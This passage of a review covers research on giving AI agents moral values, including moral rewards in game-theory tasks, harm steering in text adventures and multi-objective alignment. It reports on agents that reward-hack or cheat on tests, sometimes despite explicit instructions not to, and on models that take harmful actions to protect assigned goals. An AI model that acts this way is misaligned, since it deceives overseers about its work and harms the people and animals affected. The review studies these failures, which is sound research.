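The society algorithm has this problem because people tell it only which run is better, not by how much. Doubling all the rewards for one value and halving its weight in every group would not change any ranking. We can therefore say that a group with a weight of 0.6 on professionalism cares more about it than a group with a weight of 0.4, but not that the first group cares more about professionalism than about saving lives.

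### Whether people can answer the questions

Deciding which of two long runs was "more professional" is hard, and the kidney studies found that people often change their answers to hard questions. There are also many questions. With the settings in the paper's supplement, the firefighter test has 400 rounds, and in each round 11 of the 15 people judge 300 pairs. Each person judges 88,000 pairs on average and gives three answers for each pair. At ten seconds a pair, that would take an average of about 244 hours per person.

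Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions. They also argue that their questions are easier to answer than PbMORL's, because people judge runs only by their own priorities, whereas PbMORL can ask which run is better under any set of priorities. This is an advantage, but 88,000 comparisons are still impractical. The earlier version has at least been tried on real data about people's choices between train journeys.

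### Watching people instead of asking them

The companion paper's method requires less input from ordinary people. Experts rate how well different runs serve each value, and the algorithm infers each person's weights from their behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. Asking how much better one run is than another, not just which is better, helps put the values on a consistent scale. The method handles one person at a time and doesn't look for groups.

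In a larger version of the firefighter world, this method recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it learned 0.601 and 0.401 for a simulated firefighter whose true weights were 0.6 and 0.4. It did worse with simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads. For one driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The learned weights still produced practically the same routes as the true weights, because the roads that save time on this map mostly also save fuel.

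The wrong weights would matter if the city opened a fast road where cars burned a lot of fuel. The real driver wouldn't mind the fuel, but an agent with the learned weights might avoid the road. The test also favored the algorithm by giving it each driver's complete policy rather than just a sample of trips.

Observed behaviour can also leave part of a person's ranking unknown. If someone always picks the best of three options, we learn nothing about how they rank the other two. Asking people to compare options can fill this gap, which is a good reason to include questions in the society algorithm despite the extra effort.

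### Whose policy runs

One policy per group may be enough for a route planner, since each driver can use their own group's policy. A new driver would first have to answer some comparison questions so that the algorithm could assign them to a group. But a fire crew has to act together, so it needs a single policy, and the algorithm doesn't choose between the groups.

Suppose nine firefighters put a weight of 0.4 on professionalism and six put 0.9 on it, and the equipment isn't ready. The nine would rather attack the fire and the six would rather contain it, so attacking wins a majority vote. But the average weight is 0.6, which favours containing. By their own weights, each of the nine loses 0.1 points if the fire is contained, and each of the six loses 0.4 if it is attacked. Containing therefore also wins if we maximise total satisfaction or minimise the largest individual loss. As in the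 car study, these two comparisons assume that a point means the same to everyone.

Abia and colleagues discuss both utilitarian methods of merging value systems and methods inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which protect the people who would otherwise do worst. They report that, by 2025, researchers had proposed only one method designed for merging value systems. They also suggest choosing the merged value system whose decisions differ least from those that people's own value systems would produce. In this example, that rule would favor the nine, because it counts how many people disagree with a decision and ignores how much they mind.

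## Moral rewards for language-model agents

The agents in the civility game and the fire station learned to act from scratch. A language model already has habits from its training text, and a moral reward has to change them. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They wrote the moral rewards as formulas, so their method, unlike RLHF, needed no human comparisons.

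### The game and its rewards

The model played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's points | Opponent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
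| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers compared a selfish reward, which is just the model's own points, with two moral ones:

duty reward = −3 if the model defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise

welfare reward = model's points + opponent's points

A fourth reward adds the duty penalty to the model's own points. Under all four rewards, the model loses 6 points if its answer isn't one of the two permitted moves.

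We can work out what a player who thinks only about the current round should learn from each reward. Defecting always earns the model 1 extra point, so the selfish reward favours defection. Cooperating always adds 2 to the total, so the welfare reward favours cooperation. Under the combined reward, any penalty above 1 would stop the model from defecting against a cooperator, much as any weight above 7 was enough in the civility game. After the opponent defects, the penalty no longer applies, so defecting again earns the higher reward. The duty reward alone favours neither move after the opponent defects.

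### Training and unlearning

Each prompt contained the payoffs, both players' previous moves and a question about which action would earn the highest score. The researchers labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. The main opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five games each and adjusted about 5% of the model's parameters. The researchers repeated the training five times for each reward.

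| Reward | Behaviour by the end of training |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Defected almost always |
| Duty | Almost never defected against a cooperator, and mostly cooperated otherwise |
| Welfare | Cooperated |
| Selfish plus duty | Cooperated about half the time, but avoided defecting against a cooperator |

The selfish model earned fewer points than it could have. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The model probably learned to maximise only the current round's points.

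The moral models learned to act against the prompt, which always asked for the highest score. That makes the result more impressive, but it also means the training taught the models to disregard part of their instructions, which a designer might not want elsewhere.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral one for the remaining 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish play but cooperated less than models trained only on the moral reward, perhaps because it had half as much moral training. The paper describes the two kinds of model as playing similarly in later tests, but it also reports that the models that began with the selfish reward fell further short of both moral standards.

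These results have no useful baseline because, before training, the model mostly failed to give a permitted answer, even when prompted to care about duty or welfare. We therefore can't tell whether the moral rewards improved its values or mainly taught it to play the game.

### Other games and other prompts

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four more games, with the new labels "action3" and "action4" and an opponent who moved at random. The games differ in which outcome gives the players the highest total:

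| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The duty model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. The welfare model did worse by its own standard because it cooperated nearly always, whatever the payoffs. In defective coordination, always cooperating against a random opponent produces an average total of 1, while always defecting produces 4, so a model maximizing welfare would have defected. Cooperation was always the better move in training, so the model never had to use the payoffs to choose. Training on a mixture of games might fix this.

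The duty model's success is less certain than it looks because the models had partly learned to pick a label or a position. When the researchers went back to the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model seemed very moral and the moral models seemed worse. The results were similar when they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table. This could also explain why the learned behavior persisted when the labels changed to "action3" and "action4", since the cooperative move still had the lower number.

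Describing the payoffs in sentences instead of a table made little difference. Without any payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training. One such prompt offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean it alone. The selfish model tended to exploit cooperative partners even in a prompt that mentioned a game but gave no payoffs. So the training had both good and bad effects beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

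### Text adventures with labelled harms

The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests agents on 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels record the game points for each choice, gains in power, losses to other characters' well-being, and harms such as killing and deception.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of steering agents on ten of these games. The older method, from the original benchmark, uses an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts how harmful each action is. During training, the method subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the estimated return of any action whose predicted harm exceeds a threshold.

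The newer method leaves the trained agent alone and adjusts its choices during play:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance under the game agent + α × chance under the harm classifier

For example, if the game agent would kill a guard 90% of the time and the classifier gives killing a 5% chance, an α of 0.5 lowers the chance to 47.5%.

In the results, game points are a percentage of the points available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

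| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| With artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Training for points alone produced 62% more violations than acting at random. The artificial conscience removed most of that excess and lowered the game score by only 2 percentage points. Steering during play with α at 0.5 reduced violations slightly further but lowered the score by 14 percentage points. The conscience therefore looks like a much better trade-off, although Mujtaba and colleagues present their steering method as better for ethical behaviour, which is true on the harm measures alone.

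The newer method is more useful for a designer who wants to change one kind of behaviour without retraining, which took several hours per agent and game. The averages in the table understate its effect on the targeted behaviour, because each agent was steered against only one harm. With α at 1, steering against killing reduced killing from 162 to 50, and steering against deception reduced deception from 142 to 65. However, reducing one harm can increase another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a murder. The method also works in reverse, since changing the target made agents with an artificial conscience behave badly again.

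The paper's language-model agent, built on Llama 2 7B, scored about as many points as the random agent. Adding an ethical instruction to its prompt lowered violations from 104 to 97. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest. A later benchmark, *TextQuests* (2025), also scores progress and harm in text adventures. It recommends dividing harm by the number of steps, because an agent that plays longer has more chances to do harm.

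### Moral steering since 2025

Some researchers have replaced rewards with examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) builds on the work of Tennant and colleagues and fine-tunes GPT-4o on answers calculated from a formula. The formula comes from an economic model called *homo moralis*, a player who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

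utility = (1 − κ) × own points + κ × own points if both players made this move

The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, for a purely selfish player, up towards 1. With the payoffs in the table above, defecting gains 1 point in the first term and loses 2 in the second, so this player cooperates whenever κ is above one third. The method is appealing because a designer can set how moral the agent should be and generate the training data automatically, but someone still has to decide what κ should be.

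Editing a model's parameters directly can also change its conduct. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports that such edits can push agents towards either benevolence or harm, so the effect depends on the person using the technique, as it does with steering during play.

Other studies test how agents act in situations they were not trained for. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) places language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, especially when doing so lowered their payoff.

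The response format also affects how often a model chooses a harmful action. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses 94 scenarios in which achieving a goal conflicts with avoiding harm. Models chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when they described their next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when they had to act through a software tool in the same scenarios. A moral reward that works on written answers may therefore not work as well on an agent's actions.

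### Balancing several objectives in a large model

Companies that train large models have to balance several objectives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) surveys the methods for doing this. The simplest is a weighted sum of reward models, one for each objective. Vamplew and colleagues describe a system that combines 19 objectives, including honesty, safety and verbosity, with weights that depend on the context. The artificial conscience uses a similar method on a small scale, with a fixed penalty for harm, and it cut violations by about a third. For large models, Paunova reports that scoring content, structure and format separately raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 41.2% to 73.8%. That method is Paunova's own and ranks some objectives above others instead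 of adding them, so the result is better evidence for separate scores than for weighted sums. Separate scores also take more work, because annotators have to judge each quality on its own.

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm instead of a weight. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and then looks for the policy that is

as helpful as possible, with average harm ≤ ε

Training maximises helpfulness − λ × harm and adjusts λ along the way. If average harm is above the limit ε, λ rises. Suppose the limit is 1 and the language model could settle on any of three policies:

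| Policy | Helpfulness | Harm | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Timid | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When λ is 0.5, training favours the bold policy, which exceeds the harm limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, training favours the moderate policy, which meets the limit. It would favour the timid policy only if λ passed 3. The designer decides how much harm is tolerable instead of guessing the weight λ.

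Paunova recommends this kind of method because safety should be a hard constraint, not a trade-off. But the formula limits only average harm, and an average can hide a few very harmful conversations, just as averages hid bad episodes in the Craftax experiments.

A designer who doesn't know the right trade-off in advance can blend separately trained models. In a method called rewarded soups, each copy of the same starting model learns a single objective. The designer then averages the copies' parameters:

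blended parameter = α × parameter in the helpful copy + (1 − α) × parameter in the harmless copy

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless one, an α of 0.75 gives 0.3. According to Paunova, the blends come close to the best available trade-offs. This is surprising, since a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Covering eleven trade-offs between two objectives takes two training runs instead of eleven, and the user can choose a blend just before using the model. Vamplew and colleagues think methods like this may be needed to handle many objectives.

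Mujtaba and colleagues' steering also blends two models, but it combines their choices rather than their parameters. An equal mixture lost almost half of the game points, so the midpoint between two models is not always a good compromise. Another option is to train one model that takes the weights as an input, as the algorithm for learning a society's value systems does.

### How often current agents cheat

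Language-model agents can break rules without any villain in the story. If training rewards a model for passing a check, it may learn to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates:

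| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate isn't negligible. According to Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, agents meet such temptations many times a day. If each of 100 opportunities carried an independent 0.8% risk of cheating, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, it would almost certainly cheat at least once.

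Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% in October on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The next-best model had a rate of 39%, and Grok had 78%. Both tests find large differences between developers, which suggests that training choices matter a great deal, but we can't infer from either rate how often an agent will cheat in a real office.

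Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that cheat even while mentioning in their reasoning that they were instructed not to.

### A lasting disposition or play for the test

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that machine ethics relies too much on rules and rewards. Rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and an agent can obey them without acquiring good habits. A single reward hides the trade-offs between values and encourages the agent to exploit whatever the reward fails to measure. Ghasemi and Crowley would rather train virtues, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. To test for a virtue, a researcher could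 reverse the incentives or replace the agent's partners and see whether the behaviour lasts.

*HarvestBench* (2026) illustrates the worry with a game in which language models drive a tractor and can use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. When the instructions said that moral conduct was part of the evaluation, all six models that reasoned before acting killed fewer animals. But in the passages the paper quotes, they reasoned from what a moral agent would do to score well, not from the animal's interests. Without that instruction, one of the same models described a pig as an obstacle that it could flatten without penalty.

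The best reply to Ghasemi and Crowley is that a reward can produce a disposition. Rewards change a model during training, and when training ends the model is left with a tendency to act in certain ways. Whether that tendency lasts has to be tested, because the fact that a reward produced it doesn't settle the question. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Arth Singh, 2026) found that training on a moral reward made models more resistant to pressure to abandon their moral behaviour, while training on a random reward did not. The protection had clear limits.

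Training a model on bad conduct can also make it behave badly on other tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be narrower than these figures suggest. It may also depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that cheating spread to new kinds of exploit much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

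Ghasemi and Crowley's own proposals don't escape rewards either. One of them, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts with a template of virtuous behaviour and penalises the agent for departing from it:

objective = expected reward − λ × mean squared difference from the template

Suppose a template chooses honesty 90% of the time and lying earns g extra points. With two possible actions, the best probability of honesty is 0.9 − g/(2λ). If λ is 5, the agent is honest 80% of the time when a lie earns 1 point, 70% when it earns 2, and never when it earns 9. The agent therefore fails the test of changed incentives, because a large enough reward for lying outweighs its honesty, just as it would outweigh a moral reward. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that virtue-based methods might all reduce to a single reward, and suggest that this may be a limitation of reinforcement learning itself.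 Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment in which a virtue-based agent does better than one with a moral reward.

A good agent should ignore some changes and respond to others, so persistence alone isn't enough. Tennant and colleagues' welfare model kept cooperating when the incentives changed in the defective coordination game. This looks like a stable disposition, but it left both players worse off.

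A small change to the prisoner's dilemma could distinguish these cases. Suppose the opponent cooperated in the previous round and is certain to cooperate again, and the researchers raise the points for defecting against it from 4 to 5. The two players would then get 5 points in total if the model defects and 6 if it cooperates, so only a selfish player should defect. If the researchers raise the points to 7, a player who cares about total welfare should also defect, while one who cares about the duty should still cooperate. Shuffling the labels and the table each time would show whether the model was following any of these principles or had just learned where to find the cooperative answer.
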